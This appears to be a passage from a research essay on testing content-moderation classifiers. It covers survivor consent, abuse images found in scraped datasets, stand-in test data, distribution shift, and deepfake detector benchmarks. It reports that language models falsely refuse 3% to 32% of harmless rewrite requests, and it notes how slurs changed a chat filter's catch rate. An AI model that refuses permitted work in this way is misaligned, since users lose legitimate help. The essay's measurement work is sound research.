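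Loss of control is a separate complaint, and the answer to it is to ask survivors for permission. Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer for abused children, several of whose clients "would have welcomed police use of their images" to track down abusers. The lawyer thought consulting them would have restored some of the control the abuse took away. This is probably the best evidence that survivors might support testing, but it is second-hand and concerns catching offenders, a much more immediate purpose than measuring a classifier's recall. It is also better evidence for asking survivors than for going ahead without them.

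Asking for consent can itself do harm, because someone who doesn't know that pictures of their abuse exist would learn it from the request. Ballin and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which Ost and Gillespie concluded that telling such people probably does more harm than good, though their argument was theoretical and no survivors took part. In Monash University's interviews, some survivors wanted to know what institutions were doing and others didn't, so the university recommends a notification scheme that survivors can choose to join. The United States already has one for court cases, in which victims can opt to hear about convictions involving their images and to receive compensation. A similar scheme could ask its members about classifier tests, but it would miss everyone whom police haven't identified and anyone who never learned that it existed.

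A leaked test set could also expose survivors to stalking today, on top of the distress of knowing that more copies exist. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the criminologist Michael Salter studied offenders' conversations about three women whose childhood abuse is among the most widely circulated online. Some of the offenders were trying to find the women's personal information.

Researchers can reduce this risk by sharing none of their data. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which studied AI-made nude images on 4chan, kept its data within the research team, but this means outsiders can't check the results. Keeping data private is also hard when the classifier is a commercial service, because the tester has to send it the material. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) passed links to sexual images to OpenAI's moderation service, which by default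 kept inputs for up to 30 days. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't guarantee the inputs weren't retained for other purposes. The Grok researchers ran only open-source models on their own machines. This prevents leaks through an outside service, but a tester who did the same couldn't measure most of the classifiers that platforms buy.

The case for using real material without consent rests on what happens when detectors fail. In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *New report shares survivor experiences with tech companies’ failures*, a survivor objects to spending at least two hours a day looking for images of their own abuse so that companies will remove them. And without tests on real material, nobody outside a company can tell whether its detector works. Ballin and colleagues point out that policymakers often rely on vendors' accuracy figures that nobody has independently verified.

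Better classifiers would mostly help children other than those whose images are in the test set. Seized images are mostly known by the time anyone tests on them, so hash matching can already find copies. A survivor could reasonably think allowing their images to be used is worthwhile, but it is a sacrifice for someone else's sake, and people normally expect to be asked before making one. But a child who is being abused now has more at stake than anyone in the archive, and can't ask for anything.

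That last consideration seems strong enough to justify some tests without individual consent, particularly where police can't find the victim to ask. But it justifies using only as many images as the test needs, and it supports running a classifier inside a police force much more strongly than giving a laboratory a copy of the images. It also doesn't justify ignoring a known survivor who has said no.

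Testing only on abuse images whose subjects have consented would still create a measurement problem. The people able to consent are adults whom police identified, often years after the abuse. Their images would tend to be old, and the set would leave out recent victims, unidentified victims and anyone who wants no more contact with the authorities. It could therefore resemble current uploads even less than seized material in general does.

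### What scraping brings in

Many researchers have used abuse images without meaning to. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found such images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult sites that was available for download on Academic Torrents from June 2019. In October 2025 the centre reported nearly 680 known or suspected images of child sexual abuse and other abusive material of minors in the collection. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims, and nearly 70 focused on the genital or anal area of children who were, or appeared to be, prepubescent.

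That is about one image in a thousand, and the true share may be higher because the centre didn't search for abuse material that was new to it. Academic Torrents removed the images after a notice from the centre, but this didn't affect the copies researchers had downloaded over six years.

NudeNet labels pictures "safe", "sexy" or "nude", according to *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023), which used it as one of three datasets to compare classifiers. If an abuse image is labelled "nude", a classifier that treats it as ordinary adult nudity is scored as correct, so the researcher has no reason to look at the picture.

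The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier, so the collection influenced the work of many people who never downloaded it. In workshop slides on the ethics of nude images in research, McDonald, Qin and colleagues advise anyone who only needs to detect nudity to use an existing classifier instead of gathering more pictures. This avoids using pictures of more people, but the existing classifier may have learned from abuse images, and researchers still need images to test it on.

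The same thing had happened on a larger scale with LAION-5B, a collection of roughly five billion captioned web images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse and exploitation in it, which the Canadian centre helped to confirm. Its publisher, LAION, took the collection offline and later issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

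Cleaning of this kind removes illegal pictures that someone has recognised, but it doesn't give anyone else in the collection a choice about being included. The documentation for *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024), which took its images from Re-LAION-5B, states that the people shown were neither notified nor asked, and that this is consistent with standard practice. The practice is common. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported that a large AI training set contained personal photos of Australian children, taken from the web without the knowledge or consent of the children or their families. *Large image datasets* (2020) found infants and children in at least 30 categories of ImageNet, including unexpected ones such as "plastic bag" and "screwdriver" as well as predictable ones such as "crib" and "bib".

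Ethics boards often don't catch these problems. *Sex, Lies, and Data* explains that American boards treat public data as low risk, regardless of how sensitive the data are or how they became public. As a result, researchers got approval to use names and records that hackers had stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The Canadian centre wants boards to ask where a project's images come from and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse material out.

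### Adults who agreed to something else

Nudity detectors are usually tested on nude pictures of adults, who can at least consent to researchers holding the pictures. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images. None discussed whether the people pictured had consented. Almost two-thirds of the papers created new datasets, and a fifth of those named no source. Others took pictures from sites such as Reddit and 4chan, where people often post intimate images without the subject's permission. One described its images as coming from "hidden or self cameras".

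More than half of the papers printed nude examples, sometimes with the face visible, and five made their datasets public, which spread the pictures further. A woman trying to get an image off the internet then has to request its removal from the paper too, and journals don't usually have a button for reporting images.

Much of this material is commercial pornography, which the performers agreed to publish, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have it labelled, copied and used in software tests. *The Only Thing I Want* (O'Bryan, 2024) describes standard contracts under which performers permanently give up control of their images in every medium, including who sees them, for how long and on what conditions. Such a contract might let a studio license its films for testing, but a researcher who scrapes them has neither the studio's permission nor the performers' informed agreement.

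Performers might also have a practical reason to refuse. A nudity classifier helps platforms hide or remove sexual content, including lawful content that performers depend on for income. Their interests differ from those of someone whose former partner has posted a private picture, although the test set would label pictures of both "nude".

Narrower agreements are possible. 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* reports that Lustery, a site for couples' own videos, added a contract clause promising not to use AI to create additional content or replace performers without their consent. The clause is aimed at generators, but a site could also ask performers whether their videos may be used for classifiers. Cintaqia and colleagues go further and propose a data trust, a collection of sexual images from people who consent to research use, are asked again over time,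 and help govern the collection.

Testing with volunteers' nude pictures looks like the right direction for nudity detection, because both the pictures and the consent would be real. But volunteers may photograph themselves differently from people whose pictures end up on abusive forums, and a store of nude images with links to consent records would attract thieves. Volunteers' pictures also can't teach a classifier to recognise abuse or test whether it does, because a private picture can look identical before and after someone shares it without permission.

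### Public photographs of child actors

Researchers who avoid abuse images can still run into a consent problem. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the full version of the experiment on children with glasses. One part simulated an offender who adapts an image generator to depict a particular child. The team collected eight public photographs of three child actors aged between eight and ten, and used them to make models that could depict these children in new situations, wearing glasses.

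The team used as few children and pictures as it thought the experiment needed, kept the children's names and all the images out of the paper, and promised to delete the models when the paper was published. It labelled the results itself because it thought it unethical to send outside workers identifiable pictures of minors who hadn't consented.

In an appendix, Creţu and colleagues explain how they came to doubt their choice of photographs. Following the norms of their field, they had taken pictures from the children's own social media profiles. They believed at the time that children whose pictures appeared there had consented to their being public, and that using public pictures in research was appropriate. Looking back, they considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs of the same children, which would have been a better proxy for consent and would have paid the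 photographer. Ideally, they write, they would have asked a child and a parent directly for consent, probably in a family that wasn't famous.

Their first belief was shaky. Adults often run a child actor's account, and a nine-year-old who is happy to see a picture online has hardly considered an experiment that imitates what sex offenders do. Stock photographs would come with better paperwork, but the child would still know nothing more about the experiment. Asking a family is clearly better, and it might not have weakened the experiment much. The team had chosen actors who became famous after the training data were collected, so that the models wouldn't have learned what they looked like, and the same would be true of an ordinary child. The actors' fame was useful only because it made their pictures easy to get.

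### My Pictures Matter

An Australian project tries to solve the problem of children's consent by asking adults for photographs from their own childhoods. The AiLECS Lab, run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, launched the project, My Pictures Matter, in June 2022. It followed a controversy over the police force's use of Clearview AI, a face-recognition service built on scraped photos, and iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* presents the project as a turn to ethical sourcing. Information Age reports that it had formal approval from the university's ethics process.

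Donors must be 18 or older and may give only pictures of themselves, not of their children. The project collects no personal information except an email address, which it stores separately from the images. Monash University promised that donors could ask for updates on each stage of the research, change what they had permitted, or revoke their consent and withdraw their pictures. Monash owns and manages the collection. Police researchers can use it under the same rules as everyone else on the team, and nobody may use it for other projects.

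These terms come close to what informed consent ideally requires, though withdrawal has limits. The project can delete a picture and rerun a test without it, but it can't remove the picture's influence from results it has already published. Removing that influence from a model trained on the picture requires retraining. A donor also can't consent for a brother in the same photograph.

The researchers wanted at least 100,000 images by the end of 2022, but in September 2023 the Australian Federal Police said that they had fewer than 1,000 and needed 10,000 for the first phase to succeed. At that pace, even 10,000 would take more than twelve years. A deputy commissioner, Lesa Gale, offered to release one of her own childhood photos to encourage others. She also explained that the project wouldn't take pictures from the internet because the children in them had agreed neither to the upload nor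 to the research. Scraping 100,000 pictures would take an afternoon, so most of the delay comes from seeking consent.

The donated pictures can test whether a classifier mistakes ordinary childhood scenes for abuse. This matters because the police want to use the tool to sort files on seized devices and suspect websites, and a suspect's phone may hold thousands of innocent family photos. But if the classifier flagged none of 1,000 donated pictures, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it flags fewer than 0.3% of such pictures. On a device with 50,000 family photos, that could still mean up to 150 false alarms. Pictures used to train the classifier also can't be used to test it.

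Even this estimate would probably be somewhat optimistic. Someone who was 40 in 2023 grew up between 1983 and 2001, so most of their childhood pictures are scanned prints, while a suspect's phone holds recent digital ones. People will also tend to donate pictures that they don't mind strangers seeing, so many would withhold a picture of a toddler in the bath, which is the kind of harmless picture that might confuse a classifier.

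The collection can't measure recall, because it contains no abuse. Gale said the tool would learn from ordinary photographs to "look for what is different", but a picture can differ from a family snapshot in many harmless ways.

### Agreeing to be a stand-in

Actors and role-players can consent in advance, which is the main ethical attraction of stand-ins, but their agreement needs to specify what it covers. The paid actors in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Facebook competition, agreed to let others manipulate their faces, but a person who accepts a face swap in a conversation hasn't thereby accepted one in a sex scene. Agreeing to let a clip be used to train a classifier also doesn't necessarily cover publishing it as an example.

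Later reuse can violate consent terms even when a dataset's makers set them carefully. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) argues that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen violated the consent behind three collections of posed faces, JAFFE, CK and FERET, by showing images from them in public exhibitions about AI and its training data. The collections' makers had worked under ethics committees, obtained informed consent and prohibited redistribution. Visitors who shared pictures of the display could then breach the terms without knowing they existed. Crawford had herself criticised the lack of consent in scraped collections. If people who care about consent can make this mistake, worse breaches are likely with a consented test set that anyone can download.

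My Pictures Matter shows how slowly donations can arrive, and a fee would attract more people. But a single payment for permanent, unlimited use would repeat the terms of the pornography contracts that O'Bryan describes. Paying for a fixed term would let performers reconsider as technology changes, though the test set would shrink and scores may not be comparable from year to year. A sensible compromise might be to keep the set private and renew permission before each new kind of use.

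Consent is harder to settle for minors. For role-played bullying at a school, researchers can ask the parents and the pupils, but a pupil may find it awkward to refuse in front of a teacher, and whoever plays the victim has to face the same classmates the next day. For grooming, nobody should ask a child to exchange sexual messages with an adult for a test, even if the parents consent, and in some countries the resulting text could itself count as abuse material. Adults therefore have to play the children, which protects children but makes the conversations somewhat less realistic. The method of My Pictures Matter, in which adults donate photographs from their childhood, doesn't solve this problem, because adults can't go back and have the conversations as children.

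Stand-ins can still cause distress. A role-player may spend an hour insulting or manipulating a stranger, or being insulted or manipulated, and the scriptwriters can't know what either person will remember. A machine-made image has no victim in front of a camera but may be just as unpleasant to look at as a real one. Kale and colleagues describe the emotional toll of abuse images on moderators, police and data labellers as well documented, but treat the effect of machine-made ones on red teamers as an open research problem. Police investigators usually have formal support, although Ballin and colleagues call its effectiveness debatable, while moderators at online platforms may have very little.

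An annotator's consent means little if the job description says "image labelling" and the pictures turn out to be violent. In the glasses study, outside raters earned $12 an hour and learned only at the end that some pictures might have been machine-made. This omission was minor because the pictures were harmless, but it would be indefensible if they showed abuse. Annotators of harmful content should know beforehand what they may see, and be able to stop without losing pay for the work they have done.

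Protecting annotators can make the labels worse. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) kept all labelling within the research team to avoid exposing outsiders, and acknowledges that this could bias the data toward the team's own view of what is unsafe. The marketplace study let only one person review graphic content, and accepted that it couldn't measure agreement between annotators. If a lone annotator wrongly marked some harmless pictures as harmful, and these made up 5% of the pictures labelled harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 95%. Without a second opinion, nobody could tell that the mistakes were the annotator's.

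## Why would a classifier score differently on stand-ins than on real material?

A classifier's recall on a test set can be far from its recall in use, even if everyone in the test set has consented and every label is correct. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the classifier is later used on.

Write x for an item, such as a message or a picture, and y for its label, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The test set and the real traffic each have a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of drawing a particular item with a particular label. Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. Each can be split up in two ways:

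p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, use these factors to define three forms of shift.

### Prevalence, inputs and labels

In a prevalence shift, the proportion of harmful messages, p(y), changes, but what harmful and harmless messages look like, p(x|y), doesn't. For example, half of the messages may be harmful in the test set but only one in a thousand in use. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, because each is measured on only one class. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does change, because precision depends on prevalence. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the hate speech benchmark HateBench, 1,079 of the 1,501 texts from the language model GPT-3.5 were hateful, but only 312 of the 1,038 from GPT-4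 were. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.46 on the GPT-4 texts.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, so the items differ but any given item would still get the same label. This happens when teenagers take up new slang, or when a service allows longer messages, as Twitter did in 2017. González and colleagues also describe a local version, in which a class contains several hidden kinds and their shares change. Their example is plankton, which biologists count in broad groups that each contain many species. "Fraud" is similarly broad, covering both fake invoices and fake romances, and a test set may have the wrong proportions of each.

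In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same item gets a different label. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, compared three collections of labelled posts. Annotators of one had marked a friendly, reclaimed use of a racial slur as hateful, while annotators of another consistently marked similar uses as merely offensive, so no classifier can agree with both. Intimate photographs raise the same problem, since a donated one can look identical to one on an abusive forum.

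### How stand-ins come to differ

Scripted abuse is often too explicit. Scriptwriters have good reason to make the harm obvious, because annotators will have to agree that it is there, while offenders have good reason to hint. A script can distort the mix of explicit and indirect abuse as badly as collecting real posts with a list of slurs. Yin and Zubiaga counted the abusive posts that contained no slur or swear word in two collections of real posts. They found 22 out of 1,430 in a collection gathered by searching for slurs, and 2,163 out of 2,927 in one gathered mostly by searching for less direct phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control".

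For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used private channels to send over 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 19% of real posts that annotators had unanimously judged offensive, and 6% to 7% of the hateful items in two collections of implicit hate. The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, and AutoMod caught all of them. If scriptwriters had used such slurs throughout their stand-ins, a test could have shown perfect recall for this filter.

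Studio recordings are also too clean. Before a real picture or video reaches a classifier, people may have cropped it, screenshotted it and reposted it several times, and each service may have compressed it again. Compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. Some detectors of machine-made images look for traces of the generator in that detail, so they can do well on original files and fail on copies.

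If all the harmful items come from one source, a classifier may learn to recognise the source instead of the harm. The source might be a studio with a recognisable wall, or a language model that overuses certain phrases. This is most likely when a team makes one collection, trains on part of it and tests on the rest. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025), Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models to sort posts with machine-made images into satire, art and misinformation. All the training images came from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The models reached 96.6% accuracy on held-out examples made in the same way, but at best 71.6% on images that users had shared.

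The generator may not be the only shortcut there. Every misinformation example in the training data came from Twitter and every art example from Reddit, so a model could largely separate the two classes by telling the sites apart. That would work less well on the collection of shared images, where half of the art came from Twitter.

Labels that share an origin with the classifier can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues used an OpenAI model to label a new set of texts, and OpenAI's moderation service scored best on every measure. They think the shared origin probably explains this.

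Many language models refuse to write abuse. In *PersonaHate* (2026), three commercial models refused between 96% and 100% of direct requests for hateful text. A test set of generated text therefore contains only what the more compliant models produce. When Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench's procedure with nine models, three from OpenAI produced no hateful text, and a single model from Mistral produced 1,253 of the 5,054 hateful texts. GPT-4 had produced 312 for the original benchmark but produced none this time, so repeating the same procedure may not produce an equivalent test set.

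The models that do comply can soften the abuse or exaggerate it. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-made bullying chats with chats in which teenagers had acted out the same scenarios. GPT-4o tended to suppress harmful content and Grok-2 to amplify it. About 13% of the bullies' messages in the teenagers' chats were humorous, compared with 3% in Grok's. Mockery is probably harder to detect than plain insults, so a test without it may be too easy. But the comparison covered only ten chats by teenagers, and those were also role-play, so it doesn't show how far any of the models are from real bullies.

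Finally, offenders can adapt by rewording messages that get blocked, while a volunteer in a role-play loses nothing if a classifier catches him. A test set can therefore be representative when it is finished and too easy a year later. Real material becomes outdated in the same way, and better scripts won't prevent it, so testers have to keep adding new items.

### The harmless half

Artificial harmless items distort the false positive rate in the same way. AutoMod wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless sentences in a collection of real posts, compared with 2% of those in ToxiGen, which is machine-generated, and 41% of those in DynaHate, whose writers were trying to fool classifiers.

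A classifier's score depends a lot on how many of the harmless test items contain words that usually signal abuse. In one collection that Yin and Zubiaga studied, 96% of the harmless posts contained a slur or swear word, compared with 8% in another. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services also rely so heavily on the names of groups that they often flag harmless text containing them. The measured false positive rate will therefore be too low if the harmless half of the test set is polite small talk between actors, and probably too high if it is arguments about religion.

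Generating harmless items automatically can also leave gaps. One method is to have a language model rewrite hateful posts to remove the hate but keep the topic. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused 3% to 32% of such requests, although the requests are harmless. If the refusals cluster around certain groups or topics, the harmless half of the test set will have fewer items about them.

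### An example with overt and coded abuse

Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of overt abuse and 50% of coded abuse, meaning abuse that relies on hints or private terms. Of the stand-ins, 80% are overt, so the test gives a recall of

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

Of the real abuse, only 30% is overt, so the recall in use is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%.

The classifier catches each kind of abuse at the same rate in the stand-ins and the real material, so the whole gap comes from the mix of overt and coded abuse. A tester who knows the real mix can correct for the difference by weighting each overt stand-in by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each coded one by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Of 1,000 stand-ins, the classifier caught 760 overt and 100 coded ones, so the weighted count is 760 × 0.375 + 100 × 3.5 = 635, or 63.5%.

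Now suppose that real offenders use codes that no scriptwriter has heard of, and that recall on real coded abuse is only 30%. The true recall is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30% = 49.5%. The stand-ins would give the same results as before, so the weighted estimate would still be 63.5%. Reweighting the stand-ins can't reveal the difference, because they contain none of the codes that cause it.

### Importance weighting

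The repair in the example is a simple case of importance weighting. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier flags an item and 0 if it doesn't. For n harmful stand-ins, the estimate of recall in use is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p_use(x|y=1) / p_test(x|y=1).

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the proof in general form. Recall in use is the average of f(x) over real harmful items. Multiplying and dividing by p_test turns it into an average of w(x) f(x) over the stand-ins.

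This step requires p_test(x|y=1) to be above zero wherever p_use(x|y=1) is. The stand-ins have to cover every kind of real abuse, though they may include only a few examples of some kinds. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, point out that weighting ignores any real item of a kind that the test lacks. The unknown codes in the example are such items.

Thin coverage makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the 95% margin of error rises from about 2 percentage points to about 5, because the result now depends mostly on 200 coded stand-ins. If only 10 of the 1,000 were coded, each would have a weight of 70. Kimura and Hino describe a compromise that raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a power of one half and rescaled weights, the estimate in the example is 75.5%, still well above the true 63.5%.

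The tester also has to know the weights, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly. Estimating them from raw pixels or words can produce very inaccurate weights. If every acted video has the same studio wall and no real one does, the two collections don't overlap, and every stand-in gets a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by weighting only on a few properties, called slices, that the tester thinks are relevant. The tester could use overt and coded material as two slices and leave out the wall. In their experiments, this made performance estimates up to three times more accurate than those from standard weighting, but the tester has to pick the right properties.

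Their method estimates the real mix from unlabelled data, which helps in estimating accuracy but isn't enough for recall, because recall depends on the mix among harmful items. When one message in a thousand is harmful, nearly every message with a coded-looking phrase will be innocent, so the tester needs at least a small sample of confirmed real abuse to learn how much of it is coded.

### A bound on the error

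A well-known theorem limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that learn from one kind of data and work on another, but it holds for every classifier h in a given family, so it applies to testing as well:

error in use ≤ error on the test + ½d + λ

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of test items and some share of real ones. The term d is twice the largest difference between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on both kinds of data.

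The theorem seems to offer what a tester wants, a guarantee about real material from a test on stand-ins. In practice it offers very little:

- Nobody can calculate λ without labelled real material. If λ is large, the bound says almost nothing, even when d is small. This is the case for the donated photograph and the identical one on an abusive forum, since no classifier that sees only the picture can be right about both.
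- The bound concerns total error, which hides recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of just 0.1%. One could apply the bound to harmful items alone, but measuring d would then require a sample of real abuse, and with such a sample the tester could simply count the misses.
- Estimating d from samples adds another term, which depends on how flexible the family is. For a simple linear rule with about a hundred features, and 10,000 items of each kind, this term is about 1.8 at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

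A large d doesn't prove that the score will drop, either. The studio wall would give d its maximum value even if walls had no effect on the output of the classifier under test. The theorem still helps explain why similar-looking data aren't enough, but I wouldn't expect it to certify any misuse classifier.

### Why a ranking can survive

If classifier A catches a larger share of both overt and coded abuse than classifier B, A will score higher whatever the mix of the two, so a stand-in test with the wrong proportions will still rank A first. This may be why the models kept their order in the ImageNet and search-engine studies even though their scores changed.

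The ranking can change when the classifiers have different strengths. Suppose A catches 95% of overt and 50% of coded abuse, as before, and B catches 85% and 65%. A scores higher on the stand-ins, 86% to 81%, but B scores higher on real abuse, 71% to 63.5%. They score the same when 60% of the abuse is overt. If a tester reports recall on the two kinds separately, each buyer can work out which classifier suits their own service. Separate reporting doesn't help if A's recall on coded abuse falls further than B's when the codes are real.

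Hate speech detectors do change rank in this way. In tests by Becker and colleagues, Google's Perspective ranked third of nine detectors by F1 on texts from GPT-3.5, and TweetHate ranked sixth. On posts by humans, TweetHate ranked first of eight and Perspective seventh. The order also depends on the generator, since the detector that ranked last on GPT-3.5's texts ranked first on those from another model, Baichuan2. Some of this may be due to the share of hateful texts in each test set, which affects F1, but a ranking that changes this much is a poor basis for choosing a product.

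*Beyond Static Benchmarks* had more stable results. Its four detectors ranked in the same order on abusive comments from an existing Reddit collection as on machine-generated comments of similar types, except that the two weakest swapped places on trolling.

### When stand-ins are harder

Stand-ins can also be harder for a classifier to detect than real material. In the same study, the four detectors caught an average of 63% of the abusive comments in the Reddit collection but only 31% of the machine-made ones. A model instructed to provoke people in a particular way can write subtler abuse than much of what researchers collect, especially if they collected it by searching for rude words.

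Wrong labels can also make a test look harder than it is. Becker and colleagues had people check 900 of the texts that their OpenAI model had labelled. Where the model had chosen "hateful" over "not hateful", people agreed only 78.5% of the time. If the other 21.5% stayed in the harmful half of a test set, a perfect classifier would appear to miss more than a fifth of the abuse.

Stand-ins may also lack helpful context. Real harassment often comes as a series of messages from the same account, and a single invented message gives a classifier none of that history. The missing history affects scores only for classifiers that use it, and AutoMod apparently doesn't. Shukla and colleagues found that it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not they mixed harmless messages between them.

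Even messages written to fool one classifier don't reliably fool another. DynaHate's writers set out to defeat hate speech detectors, yet AutoMod caught 41% of their hateful messages, more than twice its recall on the real posts.

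## How far do deepfake detectors fall on deepfakes from actual circulation?

Researchers can test the same detector on deepfakes made lawfully with willing actors and on deepfakes that strangers have posted publicly. Detectors usually do much worse on the posted ones. But posted deepfakes may also come from newer generators, be in another language, or have been compressed several times, and most studies change several of these things at once.

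### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge is the clearest early comparison. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company filmed 3,426 paid, consenting actors speaking indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up. Facebook then swapped faces among 960 of them, mostly with autoencoders, the type of program behind most public face swaps at the time. Contestants trained their detectors on 119,154 ten-second clips, and a public leaderboard scored them on 4,000 clips of other actors. The final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips, half with actors and half from the internet.

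In Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public set classified 82.56% of the clips correctly, and the best on the hidden set classified 65.18% correctly. These were different models, so the gap doesn't show how far one detector fell. The best model on the hidden set, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public set. The hidden set also differed from the public one in more than its internet videos. Facebook had added new distortions, such as a dog-face filter, and included make-up tutorials and paintings because they might confuse a detector.

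Dolhansky and colleagues also report separate scores for the two halves, which are more informative. The scores are given as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A perfect detector scores 0, and a baseline that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake scores 0.693. The winner scored 0.198 on the actors' clips and 0.661 on the internet videos, only slightly better than the baseline. The third-place model scored 0.704 on the internet videos, which is worse than the baseline. The best AUC on these videos was 0.734, so some detectors tended to score fakes above genuine videos, even though their probabilities were poor.

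These figures also put an upper limit on the winner's accuracy on the internet videos. If Facebook counted a clip as fake when its score was above 50%, every mistake had a log loss of at least 0.693. The winner's average log loss of 0.198 on the actors' clips then means it was wrong about at most 29% of them. Since it was wrong about 35% of all the hidden clips, it must have been wrong about at least 41% of the internet videos.

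The stand-ins predicted the detectors' rough ranking better than their scores. Dolhansky and colleagues found that submissions that did well on the actors' clips also tended to do well on the internet videos. Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work in the real world, according to Fortune (2020). But Meta says the ranking at the top changed significantly. The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set.

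A realistic test wasn't needed to separate the good detectors from the useless ones. Even 37th place was in the top 2% of 2,114 teams, and about 40% of all submissions did no better than giving the same answer every time. Choosing among the good detectors was harder, and the leader on the public set was not one of the five winners.

Those five models ranked in nearly opposite orders on the actors' clips and the internet videos. Some of this reversal comes from selection, because a model with a mediocre score on one half of the test set needed a good score on the other to finish in the top five.

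### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test set built entirely from media that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Users either submitted the media to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, or questioned it in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. The set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It includes both fakes and genuine items that people suspected were fake.

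Seven people labelled the material. They searched for original sources, consulted fact-checkers and looked for signs of manipulation such as merged fingers, and they left out whatever they couldn't classify. When the team's leader checked a tenth of the labels, 7% to 9% of them changed, mostly to or from "unknown". If a recording's source didn't show whether it was real or fake, the team called it fake only if it had audible oddities and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. This rule biases the audio results in favour of commercial detectors.

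Chandra and colleagues tested nine openly available detectors, three each for video, audio and images, on deepfakes from actual circulation, and compared the results with those on the test sets from the detectors' original papers. They report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These falls are relative, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.43, as with the audio detector AASIST, counts as 57%. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect score can no longer tell fakes from genuine items.

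| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original test sets | 0.96, 0.87, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.99, 0.98 |
| AUC of the same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.63, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.43, 0.53, 0.58 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.53 |
| Average relative fall, from these values | 41% | 48% | 45% |
| Best of the three after training on part of the collection | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial detector | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

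The video detectors' AUC probably fell by about 41%, as calculated from the paper's printed values, rather than the 50% the paper states. The 50% figure fits only if the first video detector, GenConViT, had an AUC of 0.37 instead of the printed 0.63. Swapping the fake and genuine labels would turn 0.63 into 0.37. The paper's figure for how much further training helped the video detectors also fits only 0.37. But GenConViT caught 50% of the fakes while flagging 31% of the genuine videos, which is better than chance, so 0.63 is probably correct. The other two video detectors performed at chance level.

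Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 of them, from vendors who hadn't seen the data. The best accuracy was 78% on video and 89% on audio. For images, the paper's main results give 82%, although its supplement lists another product at 86%. None reached 90%, the accuracy the team thought possible given how often its own labellers agreed. The 82% detector missed 29% of the fake images, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake.

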